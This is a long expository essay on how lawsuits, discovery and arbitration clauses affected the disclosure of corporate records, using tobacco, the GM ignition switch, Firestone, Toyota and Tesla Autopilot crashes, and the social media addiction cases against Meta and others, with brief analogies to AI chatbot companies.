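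Researchers still have to choose what to read. For *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*, researchers analyzed 103 of the 1,982 documents they retrieved. The record also has gaps. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* describes its account as probably conservative because tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents.

*Open doorway to truth*, a review of the Minnesota trial's legacy, ranks the release of the documents among the few single events that have dramatically affected tobacco control. The documents' effect on smoking is hard to isolate because the companies also raised prices sharply to pay for the settlements, and higher prices reduce smoking on their own.

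### Would arbitration clauses have kept the files closed?

Cigarette buyers signed no terms, so the tobacco cases can't directly show what arbitration clauses would have hidden. But even if every pack had carried an arbitration clause with a class waiver, and courts had enforced it against smokers, Minnesota could still have sued because it was not a customer. Williams could also have copied the papers, if the law firm had still needed someone to sort them.

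The class waiver would probably have made little difference, since waivers should least affect claims large enough to bring individually. In 1995 a federal judge in Louisiana allowed a class action for all nicotine-dependent Americans, but an appeals court reversed the decision in May 1996. Judge Jerry Smith wrote in *Castano v. American Tobacco Co.* (1996) that the trial judge had not properly considered differences between state laws. He also thought smokers could sue alone, since each might win a large award, and could share discovery without a class.

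Lawyers then tried statewide classes, but *Decertification of Statewide Tobacco Class Actions* (Kearns, 1999) reports that these ran into the same obstacles. One class action did indirectly help make the documents public. Flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke settled their suit in 1997, and the research institute funded by the settlement later paid UCSF to copy the Guildford files.

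The arbitration clause would have mattered more, because the smokers' failed lawsuits helped Minnesota win. The companies had built their indexes in response to those suits, and Sarokin's rulings had shown how to attack the claims of privilege. Minnesota might still have won without this help, since it had the money and patience that individual smokers lacked. Smokers had failed for forty years to get most of these records, even with the courts open to them.

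Doctors discovered that smoking causes cancer without these records, by asking patients whether they smoked and counting how many died. Outsiders can't easily count how often a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose, because the company holds the conversations.

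## What car-defect lawsuits found and what regulators had missed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has long collected complaints from American drivers and kept records of fatal crashes, and it can order a recall. Chatbot users mostly lack a comparable regulator. If counting failures were enough to reveal defects, lawsuits over defective cars should mostly have confirmed what NHTSA already knew.

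### A switch that changed without a new part number

Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power, skidded and collided with another car. The Cobalt's data recorder showed that the ignition had slipped from "run" to "accessory" a few seconds earlier. In that position the engine stops, the steering becomes heavy and the airbags don't inflate. Her parents sued General Motors (GM) in 2011.

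GM had known since at least 2005 that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could turn the key. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, GM's staff did not understand how dangerous this was, so they debated whether a fix was worth the money. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes how Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a new version with a different spring and plunger in April 2006 but kept the old part number. The stronger switch cost about 90 cents more, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014).

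The unchanged part number misled GM's investigators for years. Airbags failed much more often in older Cobalts than in newer ones, but the company's records showed the same switch in both, so the switch seemed an unlikely cause. An engineer GM assigned to the problem in 2011 discounted the switch, and his inquiry stalled.

The Meltons' lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who X-rayed an early switch and a later one and found that the parts inside were different. GM's outside lawyers called this a "bombshell", MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports. Cooper deposed DeGiorgio in April 2013, and DeGiorgio testified that he knew of no mechanical change to the switch. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM later hired to investigate, wrote that DeGiorgio still claimed not to remember authorizing the change, according to Fortune (2014). DeGiorgio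 had either lied or forgotten, and his deposition was useful only because Cooper already had the X-rays. GM's investigator eventually received emails from the supplier that showed when the part had changed, Insurance Journal (2014) reported.

GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013, reportedly for $5 million, on confidential terms. It began recalling cars the following February. Cooper then sent NHTSA evidence from the lawsuit and complained that GM had left out other models with the same switch. Six days later GM roughly doubled the recall, which reached 2.6 million cars by the end of March. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but a GM-funded compensation fund accepted claims for 124. The fund required less proof than a court would, so the switch may not have caused all of them.

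The Meltons sued GM again, and their lawyers' *Complaint* (Beasley Allen, 2014) accused the company of fraudulent concealment. A Georgia judge ordered GM to produce more records before the family settled for a second time. Gardner Business Media's *Lawyers Say GM Covered Up Ignition-Switch Defect* reports that the lawyers said these records contradicted Valukas, who had found incompetence and neglect but no deliberate cover-up. The records stayed sealed, so outsiders can't check that claim. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted concealing the defect from NHTSA, but only from the spring of 2012 onward.

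### What NHTSA already had

NHTSA held much of the evidence before Melton died. In September 2007 the head of its defects assessment division proposed investigating airbag failures in Cobalts and a similar car, the Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A panel compared the cars with similar models, saw no unusual trend and rejected the proposal. Agency staff looked at the Cobalt again in 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

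The agency even had the explanation. A Wisconsin state trooper had investigated a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers, and wrote that the key had moved to "accessory", which could have kept the airbags from inflating. NHTSA and GM had both had his report since 2007. But NHTSA's staff didn't understand how the car's power supply affected its airbags, as the agency admitted in 2015, so they treated stalling engines and failed airbags as separate problems.

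Regulators also had very little time for each complaint. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that a single employee did the first reading of complaints, about 330 a day, and set aside roughly 90 percent of them.

Cooper was investigating only one crash, and he needed to know exactly why that car had lost power. NHTSA's staff had data on many more crashes, but they were looking for models with unusually high rates, and the Cobalt's rate didn't look unusual to them. Unless someone took the switch apart, more complaints might not have changed their minds.

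Hood didn't need discovery for that, since anyone could have bought two Cobalt switches and compared them, but the lawsuit gave someone a reason to pay for the work. Cooper could then demand GM's engineering records and question its employees. An outsider who suspects that an AI company has quietly fixed a model is worse off than Hood, because nobody can buy last year's version of a chatbot to compare with the current one.

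### The lawyers who knew about Firestone

In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tires began to peel off at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, noticed the pattern in his company's claims. In July 1998 he emailed NHTSA about 21 cases, 14 of them on Explorers, and he sent about 30 more the next year. NHTSA thanked him but did not open an investigation. Its head later told Congress that the agency had received only 46 reports in nine years about the tires, although Firestone had sold millions of them, and that most tires fail for reasons other than a defect.

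In February 2000 a Houston television station, KHOU, broadcast a report on the crashes. Many more drivers then complained to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in May. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires in August, and NHTSA eventually counted 271 deaths.

Keith Bradsher of the *New York Times* reported in 2001 that a group of injury lawyers and a safety consultant had identified the pattern in 1996 but did not tell NHTSA. They feared that the agency would investigate and find no defect, and that Ford and Firestone would then use that finding to persuade juries. About 190 of the roughly 200 deaths then on record had happened after 1996.

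The lawyers' fear was reasonable, given how NHTSA treated Boyden's cases. They also had a duty to their clients, who stood to lose if the agency cleared the tires. But their silence is a serious problem for Wagner's argument that lawsuits bring hidden faults to light, because a lawyer who finds a fault may have good reasons not to report it. Confidential settlements and protective orders then kept the evidence from people outside the cases, even though no arbitration clause was involved.

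Boyden had no client to protect and could see claims from all over the country. A health insurer might notice a series of dosing errors in the same way, but only if its records showed that the patients had asked a chatbot.

### The early-warning law

Congress responded within months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of November 2000, which required NHTSA to make manufacturers report possible defects before anyone had proved them. It also required manufacturers to report recalls abroad, because Ford had already replaced Firestone tires in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela.

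Larger carmakers have sent these early-warning reports every quarter since late 2003. They must list each claim that a defect caused a death or injury in the United States, with the vehicle's model and year and the part that supposedly failed. They also report totals for property damage claims, customer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. NHTSA publishes the death and injury claims but treats the totals for complaints, warranty claims and field reports as confidential business information.

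The rule defines a claim as any written demand for money or other relief, whether or not anyone sues. Under this definition, a carmaker has to report a demand for arbitration about a death just as it would a lawsuit, even if it settles confidentially. Arbitration clauses and class waivers can't hide the claim from the regulator, but either can still keep the evidence behind it out of a public court file.

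The law didn't expose the ignition switch defect. The forms sorted faults into about two dozen broad categories with none for ignition switches, so carmakers could file the same fault under airbags, engine or electrical system. According to the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, NHTSA asked GM about 17 of the 19 early-warning death reports that the group examined, and GM sent back the underlying records. The system therefore worked as designed at least until someone at NHTSA had to read the replies and see the connection. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that in several of these cases GM had told the agency it hadn't assessed the cause or didn't have to answer, even where its own staff had already looked into the crash.

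Some companies also failed to report. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million after it left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA over about eleven years, and Fiat Chrysler agreed to a similar penalty that December. NHTSA did not notice for more than a decade that Honda's numbers were far too low. The inspector general found that the agency did little to check whether manufacturers' reports were complete.

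The reports have probably helped in less famous cases. It's hard to say how many recalls they made happen sooner, because NHTSA usually also has drivers' complaints about the same fault.

### Wrong pedal or faulty car?

Lawyers and regulators have also disagreed about whether a car had a fault. In the 1980s hundreds of Audi 5000 owners reported that their cars suddenly accelerated, often as they shifted out of park, and many sued. In November 1986 the CBS program *60 Minutes* showed an Audi whose accelerator pedal appeared to move by itself. An expert who worked with plaintiffs had altered the transmission so that outside pressure would move the pedal, and CBS did not show viewers how. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991.

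Government engineers concluded in 1989 that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. If they were right, the lawsuits and the broadcast spread a false explanation, much as the breast implant cases did. But Audi owners seem to have made this mistake unusually often, and the engineers thought the pedal layout might have contributed. Audi recalled the cars and added a lock that kept them in park until the driver pressed the brake. Reports of sudden acceleration then fell sharply. So a design change prevented an error that many drivers of the same car were making, even though the machinery worked.

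The dispute over Toyota's cars was harder to settle because it was about software. In August 2009 an off-duty highway patrol officer and three of his relatives died near San Diego after a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of their Toyota-made Lexus and the car sped out of control. Toyota recalled millions of cars for loose mats and sticking pedals, but many owners blamed the electronic throttle, and NHTSA asked NASA to examine it.

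NASA engineers reviewed the throttle's code and hardware for ten months. In February 2011 the government announced that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the high-speed incidents. The engineers had written, more cautiously, that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur."

An Oklahoma jury heard a different account in 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped up as she left a highway in 2007, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had spent many months reading Toyota's source code in a guarded room. He testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle while leaving the throttle open, and that the backup checks wouldn't reliably catch this. NASA had understood from Toyota that the memory had built-in error correction, but Barr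 testified that the 2005 Camry's had none. The jury found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

This is good evidence that discovery can find what a government study misses, even when the government's engineers are excellent and have the code. NASA had less time than the opposing expert and relied on the company for an important fact, which the expert had every reason to check.

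Barr's analysis showed how Toyota's software could fail, but it isn't good evidence of what caused most of the crashes. A failure of this kind would leave no record in the car, so nobody could show that it had happened in Bookout's car. When NHTSA read the data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, more than half showed no braking at all. The trial transcript is public, but Toyota's code and Barr's full report are not, so other engineers can't test his explanation.

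### The crash data that Tesla said it didn't have

Cars with driver-assistance software can record what the software detected, which should make disputes over defects easier to resolve. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent more than a year trying to get that record.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

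Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of its camera and sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and had never received the snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That October, a hacker they had hired found the deleted snapshot in a copy of the car's computer memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

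Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial. She refused in April 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), which is now public. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but saw too little evidence that it had acted on purpose. She ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing the data.

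A state judge in another Florida lawsuit was harsher, finding that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for two discovery orders from 2023. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test records and related material in July 2025, four days before the hearing on whether to punish it. A court order does not guarantee that a company will hand over its records promptly, but both judges could penalize Tesla for the delay, and the Benavides plaintiffs could check Tesla's answer against the car.

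Bloom let a jury decide whether Autopilot was defectively designed, in a 70-page opinion discussed in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The jury saw a video made from the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the software detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through Angulo's parked truck. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver had time to react. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds, so that argument depends largely on how early McGee could have seen the end of the road himself.

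Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it.

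Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July 2026 opposing any legal duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and points out that the jury mostly blamed the driver. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's $43 million share, that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $129 million. Even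 if the court reverses the verdict, the testimony and the video are already public.

These findings are public because the plaintiffs turned down a confidential settlement for what they called "a lot of money". The Meltons settled, and drivers of the affected GM cars heard nothing for another five months.

NHTSA had found the larger pattern before the trial. In 2021 it opened an investigation of Autopilot and began requiring companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The following April NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. The jury learned in detail about one crash, including what the software had done and how Tesla had handled the evidence. NHTSA seems to have done better here than with GM, partly because it was looking for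 inattentive drivers and didn't first have to find a faulty part.

### Which Tesla buyers could sue together

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so unlike most Tesla buyers, they had never agreed to the company's terms. Tesla sells directly to its customers and can put an arbitration clause in its own contract. Most carmakers sell through dealers, and courts have sometimes refused to let a manufacturer rely on the dealer's contract. In 2013, for example, the Ninth Circuit would not let Toyota use dealers' arbitration clauses against Prius owners suing over their brakes.

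*Yeh v. Tesla, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the clause. The clause lets buyers bring claims only as individuals, unless they opt out within 30 days of signing by mailing a letter to a post office box in Fremont, California.

In September 2022 several buyers sued Tesla for claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. Many had paid thousands of dollars for software called Full Self-Driving. A year later, in *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2023), the court granted Tesla's motion to compel arbitration and put the claims of four named plaintiffs on hold. According to Carrier Management (2023), their lawyer said he was ready to file thousands of individual arbitration cases and complained that Tesla didn't want to defend its marketing "in public in open court".

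The lawsuit continued with Thomas LoSavio, who had bought his car early in 2017, before Tesla's arbitration clause applied. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin let him represent other California buyers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) covers people who paid for Full Self-Driving between October 20, 2016 and May 19, 2017, before the clause took effect, and those who paid in the next seven years only if they had opted out of arbitration.

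The opt-out was a poor safeguard for this kind of claim. LoSavio says he discovered the alleged fraud in April 2022, about five years after his purchase. To opt out, a later buyer had to send the letter within 30 days, before there was any reason to doubt that the promised software would arrive. The public version of Lin's order blacks out the number of people who opted out, so outsiders can't calculate what share of buyers the clause excluded.

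Even so, the class action failed for a different reason, at least for now. Lin had reasoned that nearly everyone who paid for the software would have read the hardware claim on Tesla's website, because Tesla sells through the site and buys no conventional advertising. Tesla answered with data showing that more than 11 million people visited the site in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors weren't buying Full Self-Driving, so the figures didn't show how many buyers had seen the page.

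Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit threw out her order on October 16, 2026, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that every class member had seen the claim. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and LoSavio's case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the ruling. If it stands, buyers without an arbitration clause will also find it hard to sue together over what a company said on its website.

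At least one buyer has won in arbitration. Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington State, got back the $10,600 he had paid for Full Self-Driving after an arbitrator ruled in 2025 that Tesla had not delivered the promised features. Dobin has spoken publicly about his award, but other buyers would still have to bring and prove their own claims.

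## What social media lawsuits revealed

Tesla's arbitration clause split buyers of the same software into those who could sue together and those who couldn't. The social media lawsuits allow a comparison between companies. Some platforms had arbitration clauses when children signed up and others didn't, yet thousands of families, school districts and governments sued both groups over the same kinds of harm.

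### Two coordinated proceedings

The federal cases form MDL 3047, a multidistrict proceeding that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has managed in Oakland, California, since October 2022. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles oversees JCCP 5255, the coordinated proceeding for cases in California's state courts. The defendants are Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap. By August 2026 California alone had more than 3,300 suits, according to Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial*.

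The plaintiffs blame features such as endless feeds and constant notifications for depression, eating disorders and suicides among young users. They focus on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In late 2023 both judges let important parts of the injury claims go ahead.

School districts sued to recover what they spend on students' mental health and discipline. Kuhl dismissed their claims in June 2024, but that October Gonzalez Rogers let most of their negligence claims continue. Her decision mattered for discovery because, while a company can answer one family's suit by pointing to the child's own history, a district with thousands of students has good reason to ask what the company knew about young users in general.

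In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and Gonzalez Rogers took that case too. Other states, including New Mexico, sued in their own courts.

### What Frances Haugen leaked

Some of the best-known evidence against Meta came from a whistleblower rather than a lawsuit. Frances Haugen, a product manager at the company, photographed thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another presentation reported that, among teenagers who had thought about suicide, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

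Meta replied that the first figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It added that on most other topics in the survey, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The slides record what teenagers believed about the app and don't measure its effect.

State attorneys general opened a joint investigation in November 2021, and families began suing within months. Haugen's leak helped start these lawsuits, whereas in the tobacco cases litigation had made the leak possible. Haugen could copy only what she found on Meta's internal network before she resigned, but lawyers could later ask for a particular study and question under oath the people who had worked on it.

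### What the states obtained before discovery

The states' 233-page complaint quoted many of Meta's internal records, although the states had not yet received any discovery in the case. Most of these records probably came from their two-year investigation, in which they could issue subpoenas. Because Meta had marked much of the information confidential, the states first published the complaint with many paragraphs redacted. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reports that about a month later the company agreed to unredact many of them.

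The states alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had vetoed a ban on image filters that imitate plastic surgery, although the company had consulted 21 independent experts about the risks. They also quoted an internal document that concluded that phone notifications made teenagers inattentive, and another about using teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications" to keep them on the apps.

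Other records contained counts that no outsider could have made. Between early 2019 and mid-2023, Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13, the minimum age, and the states alleged that it disabled only a fraction of those accounts. Several reports may have concerned the same child, and some were probably wrong. New Mexico's complaint, which was made public in full in January 2024, cited an estimate from a 2021 Meta presentation that about 100,000 children were sexually harassed on its platforms each day.

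### The study that Meta stopped

The most important material from discovery became public in November 2025, in a brief the school districts' lawyers had filed to stop the companies from winning without a trial. It described Project Mercury, a study Meta had planned with the survey company Nielsen of what happens when people stop using Facebook and Instagram. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

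Meta then called off the project. According to the brief, the company explained internally that the "existing media narrative" about Meta had tainted the result. One researcher told a senior executive that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, the company would look like the tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad."

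Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the research because the method was flawed. The flaw he described is real, because participants know they have quit, and those who already think Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better and then report that they do. But every study of this kind has the same flaw, and academics have published theirs anyway. In early 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks made them slightly happier. A much larger experiment, which academics ran with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 election and released in 2025, also found small improvements.

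As in the tobacco cases, the internal records mainly added evidence of what the company knew and how it reacted. In December 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Meta in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety. Meta answered "No." *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, calls this a deliberate lie. The pilot was not a study of teenage girls, so it doesn't prove that the answer was false. But senators could not have known from the one-word reply that Meta had begun such research and stopped it.

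Project Mercury is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages research, because Meta ended it before anyone filed these suits. A ruling in the District of Columbia's separate case against Meta is stronger evidence. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams found reason to believe that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which Minnesota had used against the tobacco companies. Meta called the conversations routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted any research.

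### Sixteen violations and a joke about drugs

The same brief quoted Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being. She testified that when she joined Meta in 2020, the company did not suspend an account for prostitution and sexual solicitation until its 17th violation. She called this a very high threshold by any measure in the industry. The lawyers wrote that internal documents confirmed her testimony. Meta says it now removes accounts immediately when it suspects human trafficking.

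This is the case's clearest example of a fault that recurs by design. A family that reported one predatory account might have assumed a moderator had made a mistake. They couldn't have known that a rule applied to every user kept such accounts online.

Staff remarks are harder to interpret. In one chat, a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug", and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." Reporters repeated the exchange widely, but it shows only that two employees joked about the product in this way. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Outlines Economics of Addiction Business Model* (2026) describes an unsealed Instagram document as a plan to "addict multiple generations" of American families. The word "addict" is the campaign group's, and the document itself treats teenagers as a way to attract their parents and siblings, much as a phone company might when selling family plans.

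Meta has objected to this use of its records from the start. When the states' complaint opened in 2023, Meta accused the states of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", according to TechYes' *The states suing meta over youth mental health reveal more* (2023). Stone made the same accusation about the school districts' brief.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since lawyers choose the quotations that help their clients. But in November 2025 readers couldn't check the context, because most of the documents behind the brief were still secret and Meta was opposing the plaintiffs' request to unseal them, which it considered too broad. Judges have since opened more of the documents, and some quotations do read differently in full. The tobacco remark, for example, was a warning about how secrecy would look, not a confession that Instagram was as harmful as cigarettes.

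In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and redacted parts of the complaint, but the redaction was faulty and reporters could copy the hidden text. In that text, the state quoted TikTok's own finding that a tool for limiting screen time had cut teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the quotations were taken out of context, and a state judge sealed the whole complaint.

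### Two verdicts in two days

The first Los Angeles trial concerned a woman the court identified as Kaley, who was 20 by the time of the verdict. She had started watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram at nine. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial on undisclosed terms, according to DW. Zuckerberg testified in person.

On March 25, 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for a woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The award was split equally between compensatory and punitive damages, and Meta owed 70 percent. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

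Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. The jurors decided what had harmed her, but didn't estimate how many other users the same features had harmed. Kaley also had other difficulties in her life, which the companies blamed for her condition.

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had found that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety, and imposed $375 million in penalties. To show what could happen to a child on the platforms, state investigators had opened accounts in the names of invented children and recorded the sexual messages and material the accounts received. Meta's internal records helped show what the company knew about these risks. New Mexico has since won a $25 billion judgment in a separate case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, which Scripps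 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) describes.

### The trials that didn't happen

In May 2026 Meta settled with the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky, whose case was due to be the first by a school district to go to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta five days before trial in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case* (2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already reached confidential settlements with him, and that his lawyers said he wanted to focus on his recovery. A 15-year-old girl dropped another test case in August, and her lawyer said she had chosen to move on with her life.

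The second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection on October 28. Meta settled two days later, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

These withdrawals are understandable, since a trial would expose a teenager's medical history to strangers, but they also deprived the public of some evidence. Snap and TikTok seem to have kept more of their records out of court than Meta has, partly because they settled before the first trial. The public would have lost much more evidence if Kaley had settled with every defendant, because lawyers in her case questioned executives in open court and showed jurors company documents.

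### A $17 billion settlement without an archive

The states' joint case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, after Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Meta's arguments for ending it early. On August 26 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, ending the trial, and the judge approved the agreement the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join.

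*Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its rivals adopt similar protections. By default, users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop offering them cosmetic surgery filters, which Zuckerberg had allegedly refused to ban.

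*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists no release of documents among the settlement's terms. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information, report regularly and be free to raise concerns with the attorneys general, but the announcement includes no commitment to publish these reports. The announcement is only a summary, so the full judgment could contain a narrower provision on documents, but a public archive like those in the tobacco and Juul settlements would have been an obvious thing to announce.

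Without such an archive, Meta's records will become public mainly when parties file them in court or judges unseal them. The settlement leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts in place (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026), so more records may still come out. But those plaintiffs can also settle, and they have less reason than a state to insist on publication.

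### Which platforms had arbitration clauses

The four companies' standard terms for American users sent disputes to different places while most of these children were using the apps.

| Platform | Where the terms sent users' disputes |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Courts in California |
| Instagram | Individual arbitration from 2013, with 30 days to opt out; the 2018 terms still had the clause |
| Snapchat | Individual arbitration since the mid-2010s |
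| TikTok | Individual arbitration until July 2023, then courts in California |
| YouTube | Courts in California |

Arbitration clauses were not enough to keep injury suits out of court. The plaintiffs did not limit their suits to YouTube and Facebook, which had no such clauses, and all four companies became defendants in both coordinated proceedings. Kaley joined Instagram in about 2015, when its terms had an arbitration clause, and still got a public trial against Meta.

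She was also nine years old at the time. In most states a minor can cancel a contract, and California allows this until a reasonable time after the person turns 18. A California appeals court held in *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020) that a young worker had canceled an arbitration agreement simply by suing her employer.

Other courts have been less helpful to children. An Illinois girl known as K.F.C. joined Snapchat at 11 by giving a false age, and later sued Snap, alleging that it had collected data about her face without permission. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Chicago sent her case to arbitration. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that her age might let her escape the contract but did not prevent one from forming, so the arbitrator had to decide whether it bound her. A company can therefore sometimes use an arbitration clause to send a child's case to an arbitrator first.

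School districts and states were in a stronger position because arbitration clauses generally bind only the people who agreed to them. Many districts have their own social media accounts, but their claims concerned the costs of students' use. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court even let a federal agency sue an employer on behalf of a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement.

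These plaintiffs also made arbitration less useful to the companies. Even if Snap had sent every teenager's claim to a private arbitrator, it would still have had to produce records for the school districts. The companies focused on arguing that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims, a defense that, if successful, would also have ended the school and state cases.

TikTok gave up its arbitration clause voluntarily. Some lawyers suspected it wanted to avoid mass arbitration, since one law firm was already preparing claims for more than a thousand young users and their guardians. The new terms let users go to court but gave them only one year to sue.

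### What the comparison leaves out

This evidence supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that arbitration clauses did not keep companies' records secret when the injured users were children, the injuries were serious, and schools and governments were suing too. Even for these cases, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the clauses, because the same lawyers sued all four companies together. Once Facebook and YouTube were going to be in court, adding Snap and TikTok cost relatively little. The amount of evidence that came out about each company doesn't help much either, since Meta is larger, had done more research and was the only one whose documents Haugen leaked.

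Adult users with small claims would make a better test, and some sued over a similar issue under an Illinois law that forbids companies from collecting data about people's faces without consent. Facebook, which had no arbitration clause, fought a class action for almost five years, failed to block certification of the class, and paid $650 million, or more than $90 for each eligible user. Snap settled a similar class action in 2022, within months of its filing, for $35 million, or about $9 for each eligible user.

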